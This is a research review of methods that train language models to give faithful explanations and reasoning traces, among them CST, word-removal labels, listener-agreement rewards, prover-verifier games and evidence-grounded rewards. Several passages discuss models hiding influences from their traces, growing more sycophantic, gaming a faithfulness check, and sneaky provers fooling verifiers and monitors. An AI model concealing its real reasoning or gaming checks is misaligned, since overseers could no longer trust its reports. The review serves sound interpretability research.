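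*Would this change your answer?* warns that results with cues may overstate how well a method works in general, citing the gap between CST's gains of 35 and 2 points. The researchers instead collected causes from ordinary use, with a model that searched responses to real user prompts for odd behaviour and then edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

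The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of such experiments. These are the models that became better at judging a cue's influence without training on cues. They also improved on new cases and on transcripts from a different source. CST did not show this kind of transfer between settings. The variety of the training data probably helped, although the models were answering direct questions, not writing traces.

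Training the same models to write open explanations helped the larger one, with 397 billion parameters, attribute its answers to cues more accurately (0.68, up from 0.59), but the eight-billion-parameter model did not improve.

### The choice of simulator

The open explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator can already infer a good deal from the original response, so trusting a bad explanation reduces its accuracy more. An explanation that scores well with one reader could therefore mislead another.

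This matters for CST because the simulator both selects the training traces and scores the results. Hase and Potts obtained gains in separate runs with Qwen3-235B and two DeepSeek models as simulators, so the method doesn't depend on one particular simulator. A stricter test would train with one simulator and measure the gain with another. The gain would probably hold for cues, since any competent simulator can understand a sentence such as "I will defer to his judgment". This is less certain for the general pairs, because their gains are small, the changes in wording are subtle, and the choice of questions depended on the simulator.

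*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related reward. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to describe how it handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responded to a request of that kind. Training rewarded descriptions that fitted the responses, with the model itself acting as a panel of judges. A different model then used the descriptions to predict refusals on new requests, and training raised its success rate from 36% to 92%. The descriptions were general rules, which are easier to check than a trace for a particular answer.

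The same reward can change a model's behaviour instead of its description of that behaviour. When Pres and colleagues held the stated rules fixed and trained the responses to follow them, failures on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. CST also changes both traces and answers, though less deliberately, so Hase and Potts had to separate the gains due to each.

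### Whether the model is reporting on itself

A model trained to predict its own behaviour may have learned only general patterns, such as which cues tend to work on which questions. *Would this change your answer?* tested for this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that a model was using information about its internal state that an outsider lacked. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but in models without this training.

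The same could be true of CST. A model might admit to following a professor because it has learned that professors usually sway it on hard legal questions, without detecting the influence in the current case. A reader would still benefit if the prediction were right. But patterns learned from one set of cues and questions could fail when circumstances change, and a model that could detect the influence should be less vulnerable. Hase and Potts do not report a test in which another model trains on the same traces, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

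## Training on explanations built from word-removal tests

CST relies on a second model to judge each explanation. When an explanation only names an important word, researchers can check it by removing that word and seeing whether the model changes its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* used such checks and found that the most faithful format varied by model. On sentiment classification, Llama 2 was most faithful when it edited the text to change the answer, Mistral when it listed important words, and Falcon 40B when it blanked words out. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used this kind of check to build training data and tested whether training on one format improved the others.

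Their models answer first and explain afterwards. The explanation therefore can't have helped to produce the answer, as a reasoning trace can.

### From word removal to training examples

The researchers replace each word in turn with a placeholder and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls:

influence of a word = P(original answer | full text) − P(original answer | text without the word).

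For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the calculation might run as follows, with invented probabilities:

| Word removed | P(negative) | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| I | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| waking | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| up | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| early | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The researchers then use the most influential word, "hate", to build a training example in each of three styles. In the attribution style, the model should name the word. In the redaction style, it should repeat the sentence with "hate" blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it should edit the sentence to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early". The researchers get the replacement word by asking the model for one that would make its second most likely answer the most likely.

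An explanation passes the test if the model gives a different answer to the edited text in a fresh conversation. Removing "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.35, so the answer changes and the explanation passes. If the probability had fallen only to 0.60, the answer would have stayed "negative" and the explanation would have failed, even though "hate" would still have been the training label.

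Many of the training labels fail the word-removal test. On 1,000 tweets, removing the most influential word changed the answer only 34.2% of the time for the smaller of the two models and 30.4% for the larger. Removing the words that the untrained models named changed it 12.4% and 13.4% of the time, respectively. Because the task has only two labels, the most influential word will flip the answer if any single word can. So on about two-thirds of the tweets, no one-word attribution could pass, however accurately the model described its own behaviour.

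### Gains and losses on the trained tasks

Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting news headlines by topic (AGNews). Each training run used 50,000 constructed explanations in one style, plus 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to limit forgetting. The table gives the share of explanations that passed before and after training.

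| Style and task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Attribution, SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Attribution, headlines | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| Redaction, tweets | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Redaction, SNLI | 24.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Redaction, headlines | 23.7% | 32.3% | 14.9% | 26.5% |
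| Counterfactual, tweets | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |
| Counterfactual, SNLI | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| Counterfactual, headlines | 8.7% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 41.7% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Training on the correct classifications instead never raised a score by more than four points and often lowered it, so extra practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains. The 13B model's counterfactuals for tweets passed more often than the constructed ones (59.5% against 43.5%), which suggests that the model did more than copy its training examples.

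Two of the three falls, both on SNLI, probably occurred because the researchers excluded explanations that broke the rules, for instance by blanking out two words. Out of 4,998 SNLI examples, the 13B model produced 685 valid redactions and 536 valid counterfactuals before training, compared with 4,983 and 4,874 after. If invalid explanations had counted as failures, the scores would have risen from about 4% to 31% and from 3% to 19%. The 7B model's fall on headlines is harder to explain this way, because at least 90% of its attributions were valid both before and after training.

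Some of the gains are also doubtful, because training changed the answers as well as the explanations. In Doi and colleagues' own results, accuracy on headlines fell after attribution training from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model, although they say that accuracy did not drop significantly. A model that has become less sure of its answers may change them after almost any edit, which would raise its score without improving its explanations. The researchers could have tested this by comparing how often removing random words changed the model's answers before and after training, but they report no such control. The gains on tweets are more credible, since accuracy on tweets rose in five of the six trained models.

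### Longer explanations and unseen tasks

All the training examples involved a single word. When the researchers let the models use any number of words to explain their answers about tweets, most scores still rose:

| Style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 21.6% | 45.1% | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| Redaction | 7.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Counterfactual | 24.6% | 23.1% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

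Longer explanations have an advantage here, because removing five words is more likely to change an answer than removing one. The researchers therefore also compared explanations of equal length, from one to five words. Only attribution improved consistently in that comparison.

Attribution also transferred best to new tasks. After training on tweets, the 13B model's attribution score rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on headlines. Training directly on those tasks had raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so roughly half the benefit carried over. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals did poorly at explaining their answers faithfully on new tasks.

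### Transfer between styles

Doi and colleagues report that training the 13B model in one style consistently improved its scores in the others. For example, a model trained to name influential words in tweets also got better at blanking them out and at editing the text. However, the number of valid explanations behind these scores varies greatly. Each figure below is out of about 5,000.

| Trained style → tested style | Tweets | SNLI | Headlines |
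|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction → attribution | 3,293 | 3,371 | 4,776 |
| Counterfactual → attribution | 4,793 | 4,266 | 4,683 |
| Attribution → counterfactual | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Attribution → redaction | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
| Counterfactual → redaction | 617 | 46 | 1 |
| Redaction → counterfactual | 96 | 410 | 30 |

Transfer into attribution has good support. The evidence for transfer out of attribution is weaker, because the scores cover only the minority of cases in which the model followed the instructions, and those cases may be unusually easy. Training on attributions reduced the number of valid tweet redactions from 1,291 to 175. A user who asked that model for a redaction would usually get an unusable one, however well the valid ones scored.

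### Training and testing on the same check

The training labels and the score both come from editing the input and checking whether the answer changes, so a higher score may show only that the model has learned to pass this test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) made a similar point about older explanation methods, which researchers often scored by how much a prediction changed when they removed the highlighted words. A direct search for the words that maximise such a score did better than the established methods and ran faster than the best of them, so if the score really defines a good explanation, there is no reason to use any other method.

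Transfer between styles only partly answers this objection. It shows that the model learned something about which words matter, not just how to fill in one template. But the three tests are closely related, because a model that has identified "hate" can name it, blank it out or replace it, and passes each test if the answer flips.

Doi and colleagues also looked at which words appeared most often in successful explanations. A model trained on attributions for tweets favoured words such as "not" and "hate" when explaining tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" when explaining headlines, which rules out the possibility that it had memorised a list of words. As with CST, though, this doesn't show that the model is reporting on itself, because most readers would pick the same words.

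A test that measures influence in another way would be more independent, and evidence suggests that gains may not carry over to one. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured how much each word in a question contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation. They did this either by hiding random sets of words or by calculating how sensitive the output was to each word's internal representation. They then sampled five explanations per question and trained two Llama models to prefer the explanation whose ranking of words by importance best matched the answer's ranking over the explanation whose ranking matched it worst. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, but not from one measure of importance to the other.

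### Rewarding mentions of inserted text

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a related check as a reward for reinforcement learning. They inserted text into a question, checked whether the answer changed, and looked for the inserted text in the explanation, which the model again wrote after its answer. The reward was 1 if the inserted text both changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, or did neither. Otherwise it was 0.

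Each insertion is either a random word, such as "robustly" in "the bike is robustly tied to a sign", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on SNLI and on questions about social situations. Half of the insertions in each dataset had changed the original model's answer, so always mentioning the insertion would earn no more reward than never mentioning it.

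Their score is the correlation, across a dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't, and the explanations mention 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The correlation is then (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.60. The table shows each score on held-out questions before and after training.

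| Model and insertion used in training | Same insertion, same datasets | Same insertion, new datasets | Other insertion, same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.18 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

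Transfer to new datasets was consistent only for opinions, and much more so for Qwen than for Llama, although Cheah and colleagues call it consistent. With random words, both models ended close to zero. In the full results, Llama's score for transfer from random words to opinions is 0.057. The researchers write that Llama's training did transfer in this direction and give the score as 0.178, but that is the score for the reverse direction.

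Like Doi and colleagues' results, these show that transfer to new tasks depends on what the model has to explain, but they are less encouraging on the wider question. Doi and colleagues changed the format of the explanation but kept the same influence, a word already in the text. When Cheah and colleagues changed the kind of influence and kept the format, little of the gain remained.

The reward also accepts some poor disclosures. In one SNLI example, a colleague's opinion moved Qwen's answer from "no" to "maybe". The trained model argued for "maybe" from the text and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned full reward, although it implies that the colleague just happened to be right and omits that the model answered "no" without the colleague's opinion.

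Separately, the researchers fine-tuned models to report, when asked directly, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this, but their explanations still did not mention the influence.

Another weakness is that the influence labels came from the model before training. If training changes the model's answers, the reward reflects its old behaviour, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the answers changed. The same concern applies to the constructed explanations for Tulu-2. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that outdated labels can still work under some conditions. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels from the original model and a penalty that kept its answers close to the original ones. On exam questions where the old and new behaviour still differed, its predictions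 matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, its predictions matched the old behaviour better.

### Short texts and long reasoning traces

Larger and newer models may not start with scores as low as Tulu-2's. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with no special training to edit a text so that the model's own answer would change. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters succeeded 94% of the time on both film reviews and a two-label version of SNLI, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version succeeded 17% of the time on the reviews and 53% on SNLI. The models could change any number of words, so these figures aren't comparable with the one-word scores, but they suggest that larger models have less to gain from this kind of training, at least on simple classification.

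Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words before editing. The edits then more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but did not change the answer more reliably. Training models to name sensible words could likewise make their explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

The length of reasoning traces is a harder limit to overcome. The tweets average 13 words and the headlines seven, so a single word often largely determines the answer, and testing every word takes little compute. In a long reasoning trace, the answer usually depends on several facts and steps together, so removing any one word may not change it. Doi and colleagues note that faithful traces would be much harder to construct as training examples than one-word explanations, because each step has to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

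## Rewarding traces that other models can follow to the same answer

Doi and colleagues could check a one-word explanation by removing the word, but a long reasoning trace needs a different test, such as giving part of it to another model and seeing which answer that model reaches. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a reward. In its method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. Several "listener" models continue from a partial copy of the trace, and the speaker gets a higher reward when they reach its answer. CST also uses a second model as a reader, but asks it to predict the answer to a changed question, while REMUL keeps the question the same.

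### From partial traces to a reward

The researchers cut each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listeners (Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral 3 14B) receive the question and each partial trace, but not the speaker's answer. This gives nine continuations, and

reward = number of continuations that end in the speaker's answer.

Suppose the speaker answers B. If one listener reaches B from the shortest piece, two from the middle one and all three from the longest, the reward is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. GRPO then compares five responses to the same question. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that every listener reproduces from all three pieces earns the full 9.

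A separate stage of supervised fine-tuning therefore trains the speaker to answer correctly. It uses the ordinary loss, but only on the answer:

loss = −Σ log P(answer token | question, trace and earlier answer tokens).

This loss excludes the words of the trace, so it doesn't push the model towards any particular reasoning. The researchers train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and merge it into the model. The two stages still interact, because the merged weights are also active when the model writes its trace. If a training trace leads to a wrong answer, the loss teaches the model to depart from it, which discourages the model from relying on the trace.

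Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus as speakers on 1,250 questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks: ordering objects, following directions, working out when events happened, judging sentences about sport, and tracking swapped objects. They tested the models on four other benchmarks: BIG-Bench Extra Hard, logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, murder mysteries from MuSR, and formal-logic questions from FOLIO.

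### The trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness

To measure the trade-off, the researchers also trained models on each reward alone and on both combined. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. Cue attribution is the share of changed answers whose trace cites the cue, which here is an answer suggested by the user. The last two columns are area-over-the-curve scores, where higher values indicate more reliance on the trace.

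| Training | Accuracy | Cue attribution | Early answering | Planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Citing the cue | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL (two stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding agreement alone raised cue attribution by about 4 points and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy and lowered cue attribution. Phi-4-reasoning-plus showed the same pattern, with agreement alone raising attribution by 3.7 points and lowering accuracy by 2.2 points. REMUL kept part of both gains in both models.

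The combined reward did worse than no training on both accuracy and attribution. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict, and their training curves show that the correctness part of the reward stopped improving. The weighting may also have contributed, because a correct answer added only 3 points and agreement added up to 9. A wrong answer that all the listeners reproduced therefore scored higher than a correct answer that few reproduced. Combined rewards don't always fail, since Yu and colleagues added their SR or CIR score to a reward for correct answers and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary RLVR.

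The row for citing the cue gives the best evidence that agreement training has a general effect. The agreement reward involved no cues, yet attribution and both measures of reliance on the trace rose on benchmarks absent from training. Rewarding the model directly for citing cues raised attribution by more than 12 points but lowered accuracy and both measures of reliance.

The early-answering scores warrant some caution because the researchers describe measuring accuracy each time the trace was cut short, whereas Lanham and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own final answer. When the score is based on accuracy, a model that gets more questions wrong can score higher without relying more on its trace. This could explain part of the gain from rewarding agreement alone, but not REMUL's gain, because REMUL's accuracy rose.

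### How many answers changed

The percentages make the gains look firmer than they are. The table converts them into approximate numbers of questions for Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Questions | Additional correct answers with REMUL | Changed answers citing the cue, before | Changed answers citing the cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 120 | 2 or 3 | 34 of 60 | 35 of 59 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 3,259 | 101 | 839 of 1,247 | 884 of 1,261 |
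| MuSR | 250 | 0 | 110 of 144 | 116 of 146 |
| FOLIO | 202 | 4 | 63 of 100 | 64 of 99 |

Only ZebraLogicBench is large enough to provide much evidence by itself. Accuracy on it rose from 32.6% to 35.7%, about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Attribution rose from 67.3% to 70.1%, about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The attribution result is more convincing when the benchmarks are considered together, because attribution rose on all four for both speakers.

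REMUL also made Qwen3-14B slightly more sycophantic, raising the reported rate from 38.6% to 41.8%. Deferring more often gives the model more chances to mention the user, but this explains only part of the higher attribution rate, because the number of changed answers that didn't cite the cue fell from about 505 to 466 across the four benchmarks.

The way the researchers detected cue citations raises a larger doubt. They counted a trace as citing the cue if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "You think", "I agree" or "Hint". Young's comparison of classifiers showed that the choice of detector can change such figures by far more than REMUL's gain of 2.5 points.

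Some of the changed answers may not reflect the cue. In the printed prompt, the user suggests the correct answer. But on FOLIO the untrained model changed 100 of its 202 answers, and it had got only about 50 wrong without the suggestion, so at least half of the changes started from a correct answer. Either some suggestions were wrong, or many answers changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to describe in the trace.

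Two further experiments also rest on small numbers. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, attribution was about two points lower than with three different models, a difference of one answer on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. With one listener drawn at random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on both benchmarks tested. Training on FOLIO's own questions instead of BIG-Bench Hard raised accuracy on FOLIO from 77.3% to 83.0% but did not improve attribution, which was 61.3%, compared with 64.6%.

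### Agreement as evidence of clarity

Sivakumaran and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that leads a listener to the speaker's conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition instead concerns the process inside the model that wrote the explanation. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly distinguishes "logical faithfulness", where the written premises entail the answer, from "causal faithfulness", where the visible steps caused the model's computation.

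Agreement among listeners is closer to a measure of logical support. In the professor example, the listeners would probably follow the trace's argument to B, so the trace would receive full reward without mentioning the professor. But agreement is not good evidence even of logical support, because the listeners can see the question. On an easy question, all three might reach the speaker's answer from a trace that contains nothing useful.

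GRPO removes part of this problem by comparing responses to the same question, so an easy question doesn't favour one trace over another when both end in the same answer. When the answers differ, a response that ends in the answer the listeners would have given anyway still has an advantage over one that ends in an unusual answer, even if the unusual answer is correct. This may be one reason rewarding agreement alone lowered accuracy.

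In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) studied agreement between models and treated it as separate from faithfulness. They took a trace from one model, had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in place of their own reasoning. On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical values calculated from patient notes, sharing traces raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%.

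Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. None of the shared traces gave the five models an average accuracy above about 40%, so more than a third of the agreement at the 66% level must have been on the same mistake. A poor trace could also mislead a better model. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell from 43% with its own trace to 24% with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Pal and colleagues warn that models may share a bias towards a particular explanation, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of its quality.

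They also trained two small models with GRPO on MedCalc-Bench, rewarding correct answers rather than agreement. Traces from the trained DeepSeek-R1 distillation led other models to the same answer 39% of the time, up from 11%, but those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%. For Llama 3.2-3B, both agreement and accuracy rose. Agreement can therefore increase without being rewarded, and without the traces making other models more accurate.

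Other results also suggest that REMUL makes the writing clearer. It raised the traces' average legibility score, as rated by a separate model, gpt-oss-20b, from 93.2 to 94.1, while rewarding only correctness lowered it to 91.1. REMUL's traces also contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", and were shorter on three of the four benchmarks. The model may be reasoning more directly, which could make it easier to understand, but it may also have learned to leave its detours out of the text.

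### Prover-verifier games and the cost of legibility

Training for legibility in this sense began with *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). Using school maths problems, they found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

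Their alternative trains a large "prover" against a much smaller "verifier". The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that do so. In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, using samples from earlier rounds. They then train the prover against it. Writing *v* for the verifier's score minus the average score for that question and role, the prover earns

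- *v*, if *v* is positive and the solution fits the role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky);
- −*v*, if *v* is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if *v* is zero or negative.

A helpful prover that convinces the verifier of a wrong answer with *v* = 0.8 therefore earns −0.8, whereas in REMUL a wrong answer that persuades every listener earns the maximum reward. The sneaky role also gives the verifier examples of persuasive errors. REMUL has no equivalent, so its listeners aren't trained to resist misleading traces.

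The gains carried over from the small verifier to people, who became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. But it remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. Kirchner and colleagues tested the transfer to people on only one maths dataset.

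Training the same text to be both correct and easy to check may be what lowers accuracy. Kim and Lee first trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own. Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%, but they caution that it wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may have lowered its score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

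Translation avoids this drawback by no longer treating the original trace as the explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which 99.8% of them did, but a translation could keep the answer and replace every reason for it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legible solutions, which a reader can verify "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", from explanations of the model's own reasoning, and say a model can produce either without the other.

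### Subtracting what the reader already knows

TraceLift, the method of Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, deals with readers who could have answered without the trace. A "planner" writes only the reasoning, and a frozen "executor" model reads it and produces the final answer or program. The executor also attempts the problem several times with the trace and several times without it. The difference between the two success rates is the uplift, and the planner earns

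reward = 0.5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

Quality is a score between 0 and 1 from a model trained to prefer sound reasoning to damaged versions of it. Suppose a trace has a quality of 0.9 and raises the executor's success rate from one in three to two in three. If the final answer is correct, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.65. If the answer is correct but the trace doesn't change the executor's success rate, the reward is 0.5 regardless of quality.

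One programming problem asks for the number of vowels in a word, where "y" counts only at the end of the word. The planner trained on correctness alone listed "y" among the ordinary vowels and also added a rule for a final "y", so the executor could count a final "y" twice. The TraceLift planner kept the rule for ordinary vowels separate from the rule for a final "y".

With Qwen2.5-7B, average success on four programming benchmarks was 50.5% before training, 52.3% after training on correctness alone and 54.9% with TraceLift. Without the uplift term, TraceLift reached 51.6%, so rewarding reasoning only for looking good was slightly worse than not rewarding it at all. Replacing the trained quality model with an ordinary language model as judge produced about the same result, because the judge gave 573 of 600 traces a perfect score.

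Uplift is a better test of a trace's usefulness than agreement because it shows that the trace influenced the executor, the model that reads it. But uplift doesn't show why the planner wrote the trace. Han and colleagues also report no cue tests, so their results don't show whether a more useful trace is more likely to disclose an outside influence.

### New readers

TraceLift used the same executor in training and in the main tests, so the planner might have learned phrases that helped only that executor. This is less likely because the Qwen2.5-7B planner also did better when it solved maths problems by itself, scoring 70.2% after TraceLift against 65.6% after training on correctness alone. However, the planner and executor came from the same model family.

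In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a "senior" model to write its reasoning jointly with the model meant to follow it, a "junior" that is a frozen copy of the senior's starting version. The two take turns writing each training response, with a random draw after every word to decide which continues. GRPO rewards correct answers and updates only the senior. When the two alternated by reasoning step at test time, the pair kept 99.8% of the senior's score alone, compared with 94.3% when the senior was trained with ordinary GRPO. The tandem-trained senior was also about as accurate alone as the ordinary model, so the training caused no visible loss of accuracy. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair's success doesn't prove that the junior understood the reasoning, since the junior may correct errors or partly solve the problem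 itself.

Evidence from models not trained this way suggests that traces legible to one weaker model are often legible to others. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial traces from 12 reasoning models to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. Ranking the 12 models by how much their traces helped gave nearly the same order for two weaker models, with an average correlation of 0.90. More accurate reasoning models tended to write less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39), though Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, wrote the most helpful ones.

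On competition maths, weak monitors raised fewer false alarms about wrong answers when the traces came from models that scored well on this test. On graduate-level science questions, this association disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for trace length. They suggest that a monitor can recheck a calculation from the trace but can't confirm a scientific fact it doesn't know. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't establish that training a model to write more helpful traces would make it easier to monitor.

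## Rewarding answers that follow from cited evidence

A monitor can check an unfamiliar fact if it has the source. In retrieval-augmented question answering, the sources are passages that a search program finds for each question, and the model answers from them. Researchers can then test the trace for entailment, which means checking whether anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the steps and the answer.

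### Three links that can break

For a trace to justify a right answer, the documents must support the reasoning, the reasoning must support the answer, and the answer must be correct. RLVR checks only whether the answer is correct. *CRAFT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answer is correct but the other two conditions fail. The question is, in effect, what the average income is in the home country of the creator of the television series *MacGruder and Loud*. The model has to find the creator's nationality and then look up the income. According to the documents, Aaron Spelling created the series, Spelling is American, and the average US income is $72,641.

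An untrained Qwen2.5-7B model identified Spelling but then confused him with Lorraine Crosby, who appears in an irrelevant document, and concluded that the creator was English, which no document supports. It then gave the US figure, which was correct but didn't follow from that conclusion, because an English creator would call for a different country's income.

Sometimes a model gives a correct answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), Jia, Zhang and Jiang show an example in which a model derives X = −11 in its trace, then gives the correct answer, 10. They trained a model to answer questions about images, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were correct but inconsistent with their reasoning also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. When they also had a judge rank the correct responses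 to each question by the quality of their reasoning, and gave the better ones larger rewards, that share ended at 1.2% and accuracy at 55.9%.

### How VERITAS scores the links

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, started from the training method of Search-R1, a seven-billion-parameter model that learned through RLVR to search Wikipedia. Search-R1 reasons, sends a search query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. VERITAS, their version, keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds two smaller ones:

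reward = correct answer + 0.05 × evidence-to-reasoning score + 0.02 × reasoning-to-answer score.

A judge model reads the retrieved passages and the reasoning that follows them, and assigns an evidence-to-reasoning score of 1 or 0. The reasoning-to-answer score is 1 if the answer appears word for word in the last block of reasoning. A correct answer that passes both checks receives a reward of 1.07, a correct answer that fails both receives 1, and a wrong answer that passes both receives 0.07. Because the additional rewards are so small, they mainly separate responses that are equally correct.

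The judge is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its labels matched those of one researcher on 91 of 100 examples. However, the researchers prompt it to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, which is a much weaker requirement than entailment. For example, Search-R1 failed on a question about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. A retrieved passage names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents. The trace discusses the passage but says it has no information about her husband. A judge could reasonably decide that this trace considers the retrieved information, even though the trace misreads the passage.

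The word-matching check is also imprecise. It passes a trace that rules out Berlin if the model then answers "Berlin", and it fails a trace that supports the answer in different words.

### Gains over Search-R1

Both models were trained on NQ, whose questions come from a search engine, and HotpotQA, whose questions take two steps to answer. Xu and colleagues tested them on these datasets and five others. Each cell gives the score for Search-R1, then for VERITAS.

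| Dataset | Evidence to reasoning | Reasoning to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (trained) | 76.2% → 92.9% | 83.6% → 89.3% | 48.2% → 48.4% |
| HotpotQA (trained) | 61.4% → 71.2% | 80.3% → 90.3% | 43.7% → 44.6% |
| TriviaQA | 74.5% → 81.1% | 89.8% → 83.8% | 64.1% → 64.5% |
| PopQA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 90.9% → 87.7% | 45.0% → 46.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.9% → 35.6% | 64.4% → 86.7% | 38.1% → 41.9% |
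| MuSiQue | 44.2% → 48.9% | 67.0% → 82.3% | 20.1% → 19.2% |
| Bamboogle | 65.1% → 73.2% | 89.5% → 88.8% | 42.5% → 46.4% |
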